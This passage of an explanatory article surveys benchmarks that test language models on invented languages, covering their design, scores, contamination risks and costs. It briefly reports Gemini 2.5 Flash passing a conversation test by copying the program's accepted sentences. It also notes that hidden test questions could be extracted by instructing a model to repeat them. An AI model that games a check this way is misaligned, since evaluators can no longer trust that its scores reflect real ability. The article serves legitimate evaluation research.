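They began with a few defining features from unrelated families. From the Turkic languages they took vowel harmony, the pattern behind the Turkish suffix *-siz*. From the Celtic languages they took consonant mutation, in which a neighbouring word or particle changes a consonant. From the Romance languages they took a flexible start to the sentence, where a speaker can place the topic or the word to be stressed. They then altered what they had borrowed. For example, one Middle Welsh mutation changes voiceless consonants such as *p* and *t* but not voiced ones such as *b* and *d*, while the Camlang version changes both.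 A model that recognised the pattern and applied the Welsh rule would therefore make mistakes.

### Making the words

A program generated basic roots of one or two syllables from a table giving the probability of each sound in each position, and the team discarded accidental duplicates. Simple concepts tended to get one syllable and complex ones two. The team sometimes chose sounds to suit the meaning, for example using vowels like *i* for sharp objects.

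| Source of the word | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generated roots | 698 | *cak*, "to work" |
| Derived from other Camlang words | 588 | *pusóruk*, "computer", from *soruk*, "compute" |
| Compounds | 103 | *kityb-chog*, "desk", from the words for "book" and "table" |
| Disguised loans, for example from reconstructed ancient languages | 80 | |
| Recognisable loans | 42 | *rajdiw*, "radio" |

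Deriving words from one another reduced the number of unrelated forms to look up. The vocabulary is not wholly alien, since *kityb*, "book", looks much like Arabic *kitāb* and Turkish *kitap*. Most words have a single English equivalent, but a few divide meanings differently from English. For example, *ṇat* means playing with toys, while *get* means playing a sport or an instrument.

The team did nearly all of this by hand. Language models can also draft new languages, an approach explored in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025).

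### Finding the gaps in the rules

Using a grammar book can reveal gaps in it. In each of three rounds, four linguistics students independently translated the same English texts into Camlang, using the current grammar book and dictionary. They started with simple stories, moved on to everyday dialogues and finished with longer, interview-style conversations. Each student translated 207 sentences in total.

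The team then compared the translations and rewrote a rule if versions differed because the book was incomplete or contradicted itself, but not if Camlang allowed both versions. The second round, for example, showed that Camlang could not express degrees of politeness in conversation, so the team added honorific words. In the third round, the team added separate forms for a "we" that includes the listener and one that does not. After that round the students had only minor editorial comments, and the team stopped. The finished grammar book has 9,477 tokens, far fewer than the Kalamang grammar.

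The students' translations grew more alike. Liu and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-2, which scores from 0 to 100 how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share. The average rose from 19.1 in the first round to 33.7 in the second and 41.0 in the third, even though the texts became harder. This is some evidence that the rules had become clearer. But the students had also had more practice and had discussed the repairs with one another, so a newcomer might still find the book hard to use.

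### One word taken apart

The third round also made Camlang's words longer by turning pronouns into obligatory parts of the verb. A single word can now express what takes a whole clause in English. For example, the seven-part word *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering", or more literally "at your answering". In the grammar's notation, a capital letter stands for a vowel that changes to match the other vowels in the word.

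| Part, as the grammar lists it | Function | What remains of it in the finished word |
|---|---|---|
| *lI* | "you", as the possessor | *li* |
| *x* | Links a noun to its possessor | Turns the next *c* into *ch* |
| *cew* | "answer" | *chéw* |
| Repetition of the start of the verb | Action in progress | *cy* |
| *mA* | Turns the verb into a noun | *my* |
| *s* | Genitive case | Merges with the next *j* to give *ś* |
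| *jUr* | "at" | *ür* |

Joining the parts unchanged would give *lixcéwcemasjur*, which is not a possible word. Searching the dictionary for the word as written finds nothing, so a reader has to recognise that *ch* stands for *x* and *c*, and then look up the verb *cew*.

### How different Camlang is from known languages

To check the novelty of the grammar, Liu and colleagues used the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database that records features such as word order for 2,662 languages. They filled in the same kind of profile for Camlang, which came to 134 features. The similarity between two languages X and Y is

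sim(X, Y) = (features with the same value in X and Y) / (features recorded for both X and Y).

For English, about 58 of the 131 comparable features matched, a share of 0.44. For Turkish, about 84 of 133 matched, a share of 0.63. The share was 0.42 for French, 0.45 for Mandarin and 0.49 for Japanese.

The measure is unreliable when few features can be compared. Awadhi, a language of northern India, scored 0.96 against Camlang, but only 27 features were recorded for both. Among languages with at least 50 features that could be compared with Camlang's, the closest was Mansi, a Siberian language, at 0.68. Mansi and Georgian, which are unrelated, match on 0.72 of the features recorded for both, so on this evidence Camlang is about as far from its nearest neighbour as some natural languages are from languages outside their own family.

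The formula weights every feature equally and covers grammar but not vocabulary. Liu and colleagues also take the count of 134 features as a sign of richness, since it exceeds the count for 97.5% of languages in the database. That is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge. Most languages have short entries because linguists have recorded little about them, not because their grammars are simple.

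### Turning English questions into a test

Liu and colleagues randomly drew 50 questions from the CommonsenseQA test set and removed the ambiguous ones, which left 47. They also rewrote unclear answer options and added a sixth, "none of the above".

One of Camlang's developers translated the questions, and a second checked them. The dictionary lacked many of the nouns in the questions. Where the exact noun did not affect the answer, the team replaced it with one that Camlang already had, so the weasel in "How could a weasel go to another continent?" became a cat. Where no substitute worked, the translator added a word to the dictionary. The Camlang versions average 7.3 words, compared with 12.3 in English, because Camlang uses endings where English uses separate words.

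One finished item reads *nosṇa müś ńer. meni myvá ghöt?* It means "A child wants to survive. What does he need to do?" The answer options are "study", "fall down", "play", "ask questions", "eat", and "none of these". The verb "want" is *jer* in the dictionary but appears here as *ńer*, because the infinitive ending *-m* on the verb before it has merged with the *j*.

### The scores of August 2025

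All the scores below come from the paper dated August 30, 2025. Each question is worth 2.1 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

| System (version date) | How it got the books | Camlang (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Text in the prompt | 46.8 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Files to search | 42.6 | 95.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Text in the prompt | 46.8 | 97.9 |
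| o3 (April 2025) | Files to search | 27.7 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Text in the prompt | 40.4 | 85.1 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Files to search | 25.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Either way | 21.3 | 89.4 |
| Linguistics student | Own reading | 87.2 | 91.5 |
| Random guessing | None | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's English score as 98%, but in the table of results that figure belongs to o3.

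GPT-4o, the only model tested that was not built for long reasoning, did barely better than guessing. The reasoning models did better, though none got half the questions right. When o3 and GPT-5 searched the books as files instead of having the full text in the prompt, they took three to five times as long per question and scored lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that searches failed because the words in a question often differ from the forms in the dictionary. With the full text in the prompt, a model can match *ńer* to the similar form *jer*.

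### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can answer a question correctly without understanding it, so Liu and colleagues read the written explanations for all 169 correct answers. For each one, they judged whether the model had worked out the structure of the question, its meaning, and the meanings of the options. They recorded errors separately from omissions. In the table, an incomplete explanation counts as right if everything in it is right.

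| System | Correct answers | Structure right | Question meaning right | Options right | No error in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text in prompt | 22 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5, files | 20 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| o3, text in prompt | 22 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| o3, files | 13 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, each way | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
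| Linguistics student | 41 | 38 | 36 | 37 | 32 |

DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood 13 of the 19 questions it answered correctly. GPT-4o misread every question, and its ten correct answers are close to the eight that guessing would produce. OpenAI's o3 often got the meaning right but the structure wrong, which suggests that it looked up words and pieced together a plausible question. GPT-5 with the books in its prompt was the exception, giving an error-free explanation for 14 of its 22 correct answers.

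Liu and colleagues emphasise a stricter count, in which an explanation must also be complete. On that count the student got 26 of the 47 questions (55%), while GPT-5 got none with the books in its prompt and one with files. This understates GPT-5's performance, because it seldom wrote out the meaning of every option. The judges marked 20 of its 22 explanations as incomplete on that point, although what it did write was right. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning from users, so the judges could assess only the explanation in GPT-5's answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have left out steps they had taken.

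The judges' agreement is hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 507 judgements needed discussion, but the second judge reviewed the first judge's labels instead of labelling independently, which tends to produce agreement.

### Recognising a half-decoded question

A model that decodes only a few Camlang words might recognise the public English question and recall its answer, or guess from common sense. In the question about the child, a model that finds only "child", "survive" and "eat" in the dictionary can choose "eat" without using any grammar. Every system answered this question correctly. GPT-4o searched the files and wrote that it could not find *nosṇa*, *müś* or *ńer*, although *müś* is the plain dictionary form of "survive". It then chose "eat" because that option looked simple and direct.

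Partial decoding seems to have helped in general. With the books in its prompt, o3 gave an error-free explanation for only 5 questions. If it had guessed at random on the other 42, it would have got about 7 right, but it got 17.

The missing answer key and the team's edits offer some protection against recall, since the options may no longer match those in a model's training data. But the question is still easy to recognise with a cat in place of a weasel. Models have probably also been trained on many questions of this type. X-CSQA, a version of CommonsenseQA from the USC INK Lab, has 8,888 English training questions, and the lab has translated further questions for tests in 16 languages.

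Recall is probably a smaller problem than partial decoding. Models answered at least 85% of the questions correctly in English, so a model that decodes the whole question hardly needs to have memorized it. Partial decoding would help just as much on a newly written question if the key words gave the answer away. To prevent this, an evaluator could write options that use the same words in different roles, such as "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". A simpler check would be to give the models the dictionary without the grammar book and see how many questions they still get right.

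Either kind of shortcut would raise the Camlang scores, so shortcuts cannot explain why models did so much worse than the student, who could use the same common sense. Because of these shortcuts, 47% is probably an overestimate of how often GPT-5 and o3 could understand a Camlang question in 2025.

### What newer models might do

Nobody seems to have published Camlang scores for 2026 models, and other researchers cannot run the test without the private books. The existing Camlang scores are therefore all for models more than a year old.

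Other tests suggest that a current model would do considerably better. Sánchez and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 reached gold-medal level on olympiad puzzles that require working out rules from examples. That seems at least as hard as applying rules from a book, although each puzzle covers only a small part of a language.

Following a single rule is also much easier than using a whole grammar. In the fictional-language tests by Zimmerman and colleagues, most of the models clearly followed the instructions for most rules, and some of their answers to difficult translation tasks matched the answer key exactly. The models tested included GPT-4o, which had barely beaten guessing on Camlang. These results are compatible because a model may have to undo several sound changes and endings in the right order before it can find even one word of a Camlang question in the dictionary.

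Sound rules may be a particular weakness of open-weight models. Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *mPhonBench*, tested such models on how spelling relates to pronunciation in 58 natural languages. The models did worse in languages with little training data. A few worked examples in the prompt made up part of the difference, but the models struggled to use general descriptions of a language's sound system. Aycock and colleagues had also found, with the Kalamang grammar, that examples helped models more than explanations did. Camlang depends heavily on described sound rules, so it may remain hard for open-weight models even as their general reasoning improves.

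### Tinkatongue, learned through conversation

Camlang gives the model all the rules in advance. People also learn languages by trying things out and seeing how others react, and *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues, September 2025) tests this kind of learning. The model chats with a simple program, Oompa Loompa, that accepts only an invented language, Tinkatongue.

Every word in Tinkatongue has two syllables and every sentence has three words, as in *banu tira lomo*. The language consists of 25 fixed conversations of four sentences each, and any other sentence is invalid. The words have no stated meanings. If the model writes a valid sentence, the program replies *koro* and continues the conversation. If not, it replies *moko lira bani* and the attempt ends. The prompt explains these replies and the basic rules, and asks the model to complete three conversations.

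Swain and colleagues ran three small models ten times each. On average, 34% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's sentences were valid, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for GPT-4o mini. No model completed a conversation within 100 responses. The averages hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test with Zingaloom, a second language with the same structure but different words.

One of the measures is faulty. All three models received a perfect score for recovering from negative feedback, even in runs where they never produced a valid sentence. The prompt also gives the rule that neighbouring sentences in the language always share a word, but at least two of the 25 conversations break it.

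In a published transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the same few words in different orders for more than 100 responses, with little success. It then repeated the program's sentence, and the program accepted it. By copying each new sentence, Gemini got through a whole conversation and the program started another. Since no sentence outside the list is valid, a model cannot apply a rule to say something new. It can learn at most which strings the program accepts.

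Swain and colleagues also printed every sentence of both languages in their paper, so a model trained on the paper could have seen every accepted answer. Replacing the words with new ones, as Zingaloom does, would restore the test and take little work, because there are no meanings to translate and no grammar book to rewrite.

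## What such tests cost to make and keep clean

An evaluator who builds a test on an existing language can use work that others have already done. *LingGym*, for example, takes its material from open-access grammars, which linguists usually write after fieldwork and long collaboration with native speakers. Evaluators who invent a language have to do the equivalent work themselves.

| Test | Making the language | Making and checking the items | Human comparison |
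|---|---|---|---|
| Camlang (Liu and colleagues) | One lead designer and three other linguistics students | One translator and one reviewer for 47 questions | One student, about 11 minutes per question |
| Kanuri translation | Already existed; researchers scanned a 373-page grammar and corrected the text by hand | 1,000 new sentences | One linguist; speakers judged the translations |
| 21 published conlangs (Jeong and colleagues) | Already existed | Sentence pairs from public collections and more than 30 websites, filtered automatically | No native speakers to compare with |
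| Respelled olympiad puzzles (LINGOLY-TOO) | Already existed; experts wrote respelling rules for each of 82 puzzles | Two olympiad medallists checked a sample | 172 adults, up to 45 minutes each |
| 2026 olympiad puzzles (Sánchez and colleagues) | Already existed | A committee wrote five problems; at least two jurors marked each solution | 255 contestants |

Camlang needed a lot of linguistic labour for a test of 47 questions. The trial translations that exposed gaps in its grammar came to 828 sentences, or about 18 per question. Liu and colleagues describe this work in detail but don't report the hours or pay involved. They did time the student who provided the human baseline, who took 671 seconds per question, or nearly nine hours in total. The trial with respelled puzzles could have taken up to 129 hours of volunteers' time. The science benchmark GPQA, which didn't require creating a language,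 cost about $270 per question.

Most of Camlang's cost is fixed, because each extra question needs only a translator and a reviewer. Liu and colleagues plan to add translation, parsing and mathematics tasks, which would spread the fixed cost over more questions. But all the tasks would depend on the same grammar book and dictionary, so a leak would compromise every task.

A language with only a few rules takes much less work to make. Zimmerman and colleagues put short sets of rules in the prompt and needed no dictionary, though they still had to check for contamination. They searched open training corpora for the beginnings of their tasks and answers and found only very short matches. Where they could, they built rules around letter or word pairs that are very rare in English. They conclude only that the training data did not contain all of their tasks and answer keys.

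### Languages built by models

Alper, Yanuka and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangCrafter*, try to cut the cost by having a language model build the whole language. Their program keeps a written description of the language, called the sketch, and gives it back to the model at every stage.

The model generates the sounds first, then the grammar, then the vocabulary. Models tend to invent similar languages, so the program leaves some choices to chance. Before the sound and grammar stages, the model writes a checklist of ten features, such as basic word order, with five options for each. A random-number generator picks one option per feature, and the model writes a description to match. The model then checks the description for contradictions and gaps and revises it until it finds no more errors or reaches a limit. Finally, it translates sentences into the language. If a sentence needs a word or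 rule that the description lacks, the model invents one, and the program can add it to the description.

Alper and colleagues measured how much the languages differed from one another and whether each followed its own rules. For diversity, OpenAI's o3 model recorded 16 basic features of each language. The score for N languages is the average share of features on which two of them differ:

D = (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ (features that differ between the two languages / 16),

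where the sum runs over all pairs. A score of 0.5 means that two languages differ, on average, on eight of the 16 features. For consistency, the model translated ten fixed English sentences into each language, and o3 judged whether each translation followed the rules in the sketch. The score is the share of translations that fully did. The table shows results for about 20 languages per set-up, all built by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

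| Set-up | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language from one prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Separate stages | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Stages and random choices | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Stages, random choices and self-revision | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Forcing variety may reduce consistency. In a separate comparison without self-revision, adding the random choices lowered consistency from 0.59 to 0.43. With the full method, two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.38 and 0.39 on consistency.

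A consistency of 0.54 is too low for an answer key, though it might be good enough for a fantasy novel. Nearly half of the sentences break the language's own rules, so a model that applied the rules correctly would lose marks. The high diversity may also be a drawback. Natural languages score 0.43 on diversity, and Alper and colleagues welcome the extra variety for fiction and games, but Liu and colleagues wanted Camlang to be plausible as a human language because they feared that an unnatural one would test symbol manipulation instead of language learning.

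To check the automatic scores, two doctoral students in linguistics reviewed one model's 20 languages and 200 translations, which took about 35 hours in total. Their average consistency ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with o3's, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The students agreed with each other only moderately (0.43 after correcting for chance). A pilot had shown that judging from scratch would take too long, so they saw o3's verdict next to each sentence, which probably raised the correlation with its ratings. But o3 was stricter than the students, so the true consistency may be somewhat above 0.54.

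Alper and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the linguists to grammars that allow more than one analysis. This is a serious problem for a benchmark, which needs a grammar that determines whether an answer is right. The 35 hours covered only the checking. There was also a computing cost, which they describe in the main text as "substantial" without giving a figure.

### Common grammar is easier than rare grammar

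In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat describe a similar system but test its grammar stage separately. The model has to rearrange an English sentence and label its words to fit a given grammar. For a language that puts the verb first, "the cat caught the fish" should become "caught the cat the fish". In preliminary tests, models struggled to follow the whole grammar in one prompt, so the system changes one feature at a time, such as word order, case or tense. It replaces the English words with invented ones later.

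The test has 45 sentences in each of nine grammars. One of the two researchers, a trained linguist, wrote all 405 correct answers. Eight of the grammars borrow features from real languages such as Welsh, Turkish and Fijian, and the ninth, called "hard", combines rare features. The error score averages mistakes in word order and in grammatical labels, and 0 is perfect.

The models' average error was 28 for the Welsh-like grammar and 85 for the hard one. With four worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 15 over all nine grammars, GPT-5 averaged 35 and GPT-4o mini averaged 68. Given "The children played in the park" for the hard grammar, GPT-4o mini answered "park the in played children the", the English sentence backwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost everything right but left in the English word "in", although it had already marked the location with a prefix.

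Models also made more word-order mistakes in grammars with rare word orders, such as those that put the object first. Moving words into a rare order takes no more steps than moving them into a common one, so Taguchi and Sproat suspect that the models' training data contains fewer descriptions of such languages. The correlation is weak (0.29), and each result comes from a single run.

The finished languages also keep traces of English, such as the helping verb *do* and word-for-word copies of English expressions. Their words are very regular because the system can add only prefixes and suffixes, and it always uses the same one for a given meaning. Such a system would therefore give a benchmark writer the most reliable answers for ordinary grammars, which are the least useful for testing how a model handles unfamiliar ones.

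All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes.

### A model writing a test for models

Better models would not fully solve the problem of using a model to write, translate and grade a test for other models. In ConlangCrafter, the same model writes and checks the draft, so a misunderstanding can survive every round of revision. Alper and colleagues used a different developer's model as the judge to avoid favouring the writer's output, but models from different developers train on much of the same text and may share mistakes. A tested model that misread a rule as the writer did would gain marks. Something similar may have happened with the machine-translated Greek version of GSM8K, which seemed to favour models fine-tuned on text from the translator's model family.

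The writer's ability also limits how hard the test can be. If the model writing the test cannot apply a complicated rule, it cannot produce a correct answer key for testing a stronger model that can.

Evaluators could reduce both problems by having ordinary code do the translating. In Taguchi and Sproat's system, the model already writes a Python program that generates the invented words. An evaluator could extend such a program to handle endings, sound changes and word order, so that the answers would follow from the rules. A linguist would then check one program instead of hundreds of sentences. The evaluator would still have to show that people can learn the language, since neither paper's main results include a person learning one.

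### Withholding, restricting and regenerating

Withholding the grammar book and dictionary, as Liu and colleagues do with Camlang, keeps a language unseen but prevents anyone else from repeating the test. A less strict option is gated release, where users must request access or accept conditions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that a gated test can still reach training data indirectly, for example through a larger dataset that includes it or another model's output. They also discuss having a trusted third party run the test. One such system, TRUCE, can combine the model and the test inside a secure computing environment, but commercial developers rarely hand over their models.

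An evaluator can also publish a program that generates languages and make a new one for each round of testing. Each language then has to stay secret only until the models have taken the test. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare, however, because some languages are easier than others. Taguchi and Sproat found average error rates from 28 to 85 depending on the grammar, so a model could appear to improve just because the new language was easier. Averaging over many languages would reduce this problem. Keeping the grammar and changing only the words would nearly remove it, but models would then become familiar with the grammar.

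### Tests that models can take but not train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that lets models answer them but not learn from them. The proposal relies on how Transformers, the design behind most current language models, process text. A Transformer has a stack of layers, and each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Models normally cache these numbers to avoid recomputing them.

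A model can answer a question using only this cache and its internal state for the question's last token, taken just before the final layer. It runs that state through the final layer, chooses the first token of its answer and continues as usual. Ordinary training needs the text itself, because the training program checks the model's prediction of each token against it.

The test makers would run each question through a chosen "anchor" model and publish the cache, the internal state and the plain-text answer. They would keep the question's wording private. Each model represents text with different numbers, so an evaluator would have to convert the anchor model's numbers for the model being tested. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest calculating the conversion from the two models' weights. In the longer term, they would describe each model's internal states by their similarity to a shared set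 of sample texts.

Their case rests on other groups' work. In one experiment, researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another without much loss in performance. That is encouraging, but it does not show that a model would score the same on a converted test as on the original, especially in a language where one wrong letter can change the answer.

The cache format also takes up a lot of space. For Llama 2 7B, a cache for 100,000 tokens needs 50 GB. At that rate, Camlang's 9,477-token grammar book would need nearly 5 GB. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a compression method that keeps only 0.7% of a cache with little effect on performance, but compressing a dictionary that much might discard the entry needed to answer a question.

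The format does not suit conversations, agent tasks or tests that adapt to the model's answers, because later inputs depend on earlier outputs. It also excludes models that are not Transformers. Evaluators could not read the questions to check their quality, although test makers could publish comparisons of the anchor model's results on the plain and encoded versions.

The questions may not stay private either. Researchers have reconstructed text from caches, mostly in models with an older form of attention. A simpler attack may also work, because anyone who loads the cache can add an instruction after it, such as a request to repeat the question. The plain-text answers are harmless if they are multiple-choice letters, but if the task is to translate into the invented language, they would reveal sentences in that language.

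### Training on invented languages in general

Even if one language is kept secret, a developer can still train a model on many others. The 4-billion-parameter model that practised translating with dictionaries and grammar passages improved on Kalamang without seeing any Kalamang in training. Jeong and colleagues' collection makes it easy to fine-tune a model on existing conlangs, and programs that generate languages could supply far more practice material. Taguchi and Sproat have released their code, and Alper and colleagues say they will release theirs.

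Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, show how far practice on made-up sequences can carry over. They trained a model with about 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of artificial data and no real text. Each training sequence came from a new random program with 8 to 32 hidden variables. The variables changed according to randomly chosen rules, some less often than others, and at each step the program output one byte, which can take 256 possible values. Since no program appeared twice, the model could predict a sequence well only by working out its pattern from the part it had already seen.

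With no further training, the model then processed Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Blind guessing takes 8 bits to encode each byte, and better predictions take fewer. The model needed fewer bits per byte as it processed more text, reaching between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. It also compressed source code, piano music and speech better than the standard compression programs tested.

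This is still far from passing a test like Camlang. The artificial sequences had no meanings, the model had no grammar book, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did not try it on an invented-language benchmark. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, far more than Camlang's books contain, and even with that much text the model predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. Real text also influenced the design indirectly, because the researchers chose the training settings by how well the results carried over to natural languages.

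The result shows that practising on artificial languages can make a model better at picking up unfamiliar ones. For this reason, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest adding their sequences to ordinary pretraining. If developers did the same with generated grammars and dictionaries, a newly invented language would still have new words and rules, but models would already have practised learning a language from a book.

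A model that had practised on thousands of generated languages might do well on another one and still struggle with a handmade language such as Camlang. Taguchi and Sproat's generated languages string together regular prefixes and suffixes, while Camlang's sound changes often merge the parts of a word. An evaluator could look for this effect of practice by testing models on both kinds of language. People would have to take both tests as well, because the handmade language might be harder.

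## What a score in an invented language shows

GPT-5 answered 45 of the 47 Camlang questions correctly in English and 22 in Camlang, a fall of 49 percentage points. Moving a test into Camlang changes much more than what the model can remember, so this fall does not measure how much contamination raised the English score. That amount is the difference between the model's English score and the score it would have got on the same English questions if nothing had leaked.

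If GPT-5 would have scored 90% in English without leaks, then leaks account for about 6 of the 49 points it lost in Camlang, and the difficulty of using Camlang accounts for the other 43. If it would have scored 60%, leaks account for 36 points and Camlang for 13. The published scores fit both cases. GPT-5's English score without leaks would presumably be no lower than its Camlang score, so leaks could account for at most 49 points, but that limit is too high to be useful.

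Scores also fall when the questions have not leaked. The four models that Khouja and colleagues tested on unpublished olympiad puzzles lost an average of 6 points after the puzzles were respelled. To measure how much leaks have raised scores on an English benchmark, it is better to write new English questions of the same difficulty, which takes far less work than inventing a language.

### Separating the sources of difficulty

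To read a Camlang question, a model has to split each word into parts, undo the sound changes, find the parts in the dictionary and combine them according to the grammar. In the question about the child who wants to survive, the verb *fa* ("do") is hard to recognize in the word *myvá*, and *xöt* ("need") appears as *ghöt*. A model that knows every grammar rule but searches the dictionary for *myvá* finds no entry.

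The format adds difficulties that have little to do with grammar. The short questions come with a whole grammar book and dictionary, and the unusual spellings probably split into many short tokens. The required answer format can also matter. Sánchez and colleagues found that small models lost 4.7 points on olympiad puzzles when they had to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

An evaluator can separate these difficulties by running the test in several versions and comparing the scores.

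| Compare | With | The difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Published English questions | New English questions of equal difficulty | Contamination |
| English questions alone | The same questions with the grammar book and dictionary attached | The long prompt |
| English questions with the books | The same questions respelled by a rule, with the key supplied | Unfamiliar tokens and the work of undoing the spelling |
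| The full invented-language test | The same test with a gloss (a part-by-part translation) for each word | Dictionary lookup and sound changes |
| The full invented-language test | The same questions without the books | What the model gains from the books |
| The model's fall from English | The fall for a group of people with the same books | Whether the language is hard for any learner |

The differences may not add up to the whole drop in score. For example, a long prompt may lower the score more when its words are also unfamiliar.

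Making the version of Camlang with glosses would take almost no extra work, because the translators already wrote a gloss for every question. The gloss for the question about the cat is "cat=TOP how go-INF=can another continent-GEN?", where TOP marks the topic, INF the infinitive and GEN the genitive. If GPT-5 scored 90% with these glosses, most of its trouble would be in finding words, whereas a score still near 47% would mean the trouble was in putting them together.

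A run without the books would show whether the questions give anything away through loanwords or implausible options. Liu and colleagues did not report such a run. They ran the English questions without the books and compared the models with one student. Bafna and colleagues came closer to a full set of runs, testing their disguised languages with and without each material. With the disguised text alone, GPT-5.1 scored below 5 BLEU in every language.

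The student scored only two questions lower in Camlang than in English. The student took the Camlang version first, so seeing the questions again may have raised the English score, and the drop due to Camlang itself may be even smaller. But one linguistics student's result is not enough to estimate how much a typical person's score would fall.

### Testing explanations separately from examples

Researchers have isolated one difficulty, the use of grammar rules, in controlled experiments. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested whether models learn from a grammar book's explanations or only from the translated examples beside them. They made new languages by enciphering French and Latin, replacing some letters with a consonant and a vowel and others with a single letter. They avoided simple substitution because earlier work had shown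 that models could decipher it.

Every prompt included dictionary entries for the words to be translated. One version contained nothing else, another added the relevant passage of the grammar book, and a third added only the example translations from that passage. For example, "the large horses" in French is *les grands chevaux*. The dictionary lists *cheval* for "horse", and the grammar explains that nouns ending in *-al* usually change to *-aux* in the plural. A model that doesn't apply the rule writes the cipher equivalent of *chevals*. The grammar contains the translated forms of some test words, which a model can copy, but most test words don't appear in it, so the model has to apply the rule.

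The test has 1,400 items, 100 for each of 14 grammatical points. Each item has its own cipher key, which stays the same across all versions of the prompt. The results therefore do not depend on whether one set of invented words happens to be easy or hard, as they might if every item used the same invented language.

Marmonier and colleagues found that models can learn from grammatical explanations, though less well as the grammar becomes more complex. This seems to contradict Aycock and colleagues, who found that explanations gave no significant advantage over examples in Kalamang. The studies' different designs probably explain much of the disagreement. Marmonier and colleagues supplied the dictionary entries and tested a few rules at a time, so a model's use of a rule could affect the score. In a full Kalamang translation, missing vocabulary may hide whether the model used a rule.

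Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on worked solutions in enciphered French and left Latin out of the training to see whether the skill carried over. Training helped considerably, but the gains did not extend well to unfamiliar or more complex grammar. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Unfamiliar rules and unfamiliar tokens

The September 2026 study by Zimmerman and colleagues gives the best look at how unfamiliar tokens might lower a score, although its main question was whether models can follow described rules. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

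One group of tasks used letter pairs that are very rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, then another after a prompt that merely listed the rare pairs, and then a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models only echoed their prompts, the last two stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in each output that were on the rare list, after the researchers removed other text such as the model's reasoning.

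| Model | Ordinary story (%) | Pairs listed in the prompt (%) | Pairs used as a language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

Llama 3, the only one of the models without instruction training, barely used the pairs even when told to, and its result was not significantly different when the prompt only listed them.

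Another group of tasks required an extra verb beside every main verb, irrelevant to the sentence and ending in *-qw*. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, the paired verbs became less similar in all the models. The number of correctly marked verbs also fell, so the stricter rule seems to have reduced accuracy on other parts of the task.

The hardest tasks were translations between two fictional systems, with about 15 rules in one task and 17 in the other. In the 15-rule task, the ending *-qw* marks the past in one system and the future in the other, so copying it gives the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. In the 17-rule task, the answer consists mostly of digits and punctuation, and none of its symbols appear in the prompt. On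 a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

The two translation tasks have nearly the same number of rules, so the unfamiliar symbols are a likely cause of the drop. Zimmerman and colleagues ranked their seven tasks by how finely tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, broke up an example answer for each. The ranking nearly matched the order of difficulty for the models, differing only in swaps between neighbours. The story in rare letter pairs has essentially one rule, yet most models did worse on it than on the double verbs, which have two or three. The best single predictor of a low score was that the answer contained no ordinary English.

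They call this analysis exploratory and do not recommend their tasks as benchmarks. The evidence is thin because there were only seven tasks, each with its own scoring method, and the tokenizer ranking came from one example answer per task. Text without English words is also unfamiliar in many ways besides its tokens. When Khouja and colleagues split puzzle words into single letters, the results were also ambiguous. Still, an evaluator has reason to suspect that spelling causes some of the drop in scores on a test like Camlang, and the respelled English control could measure how much.

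### How much 47 questions can settle

Liu and colleagues drew the Camlang questions at random from a larger set, so another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. In 2024 Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that question-and-answer evaluations usually lacked error bars, and the Camlang scores have none. For right-or-wrong tests of 15 to 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the interval is

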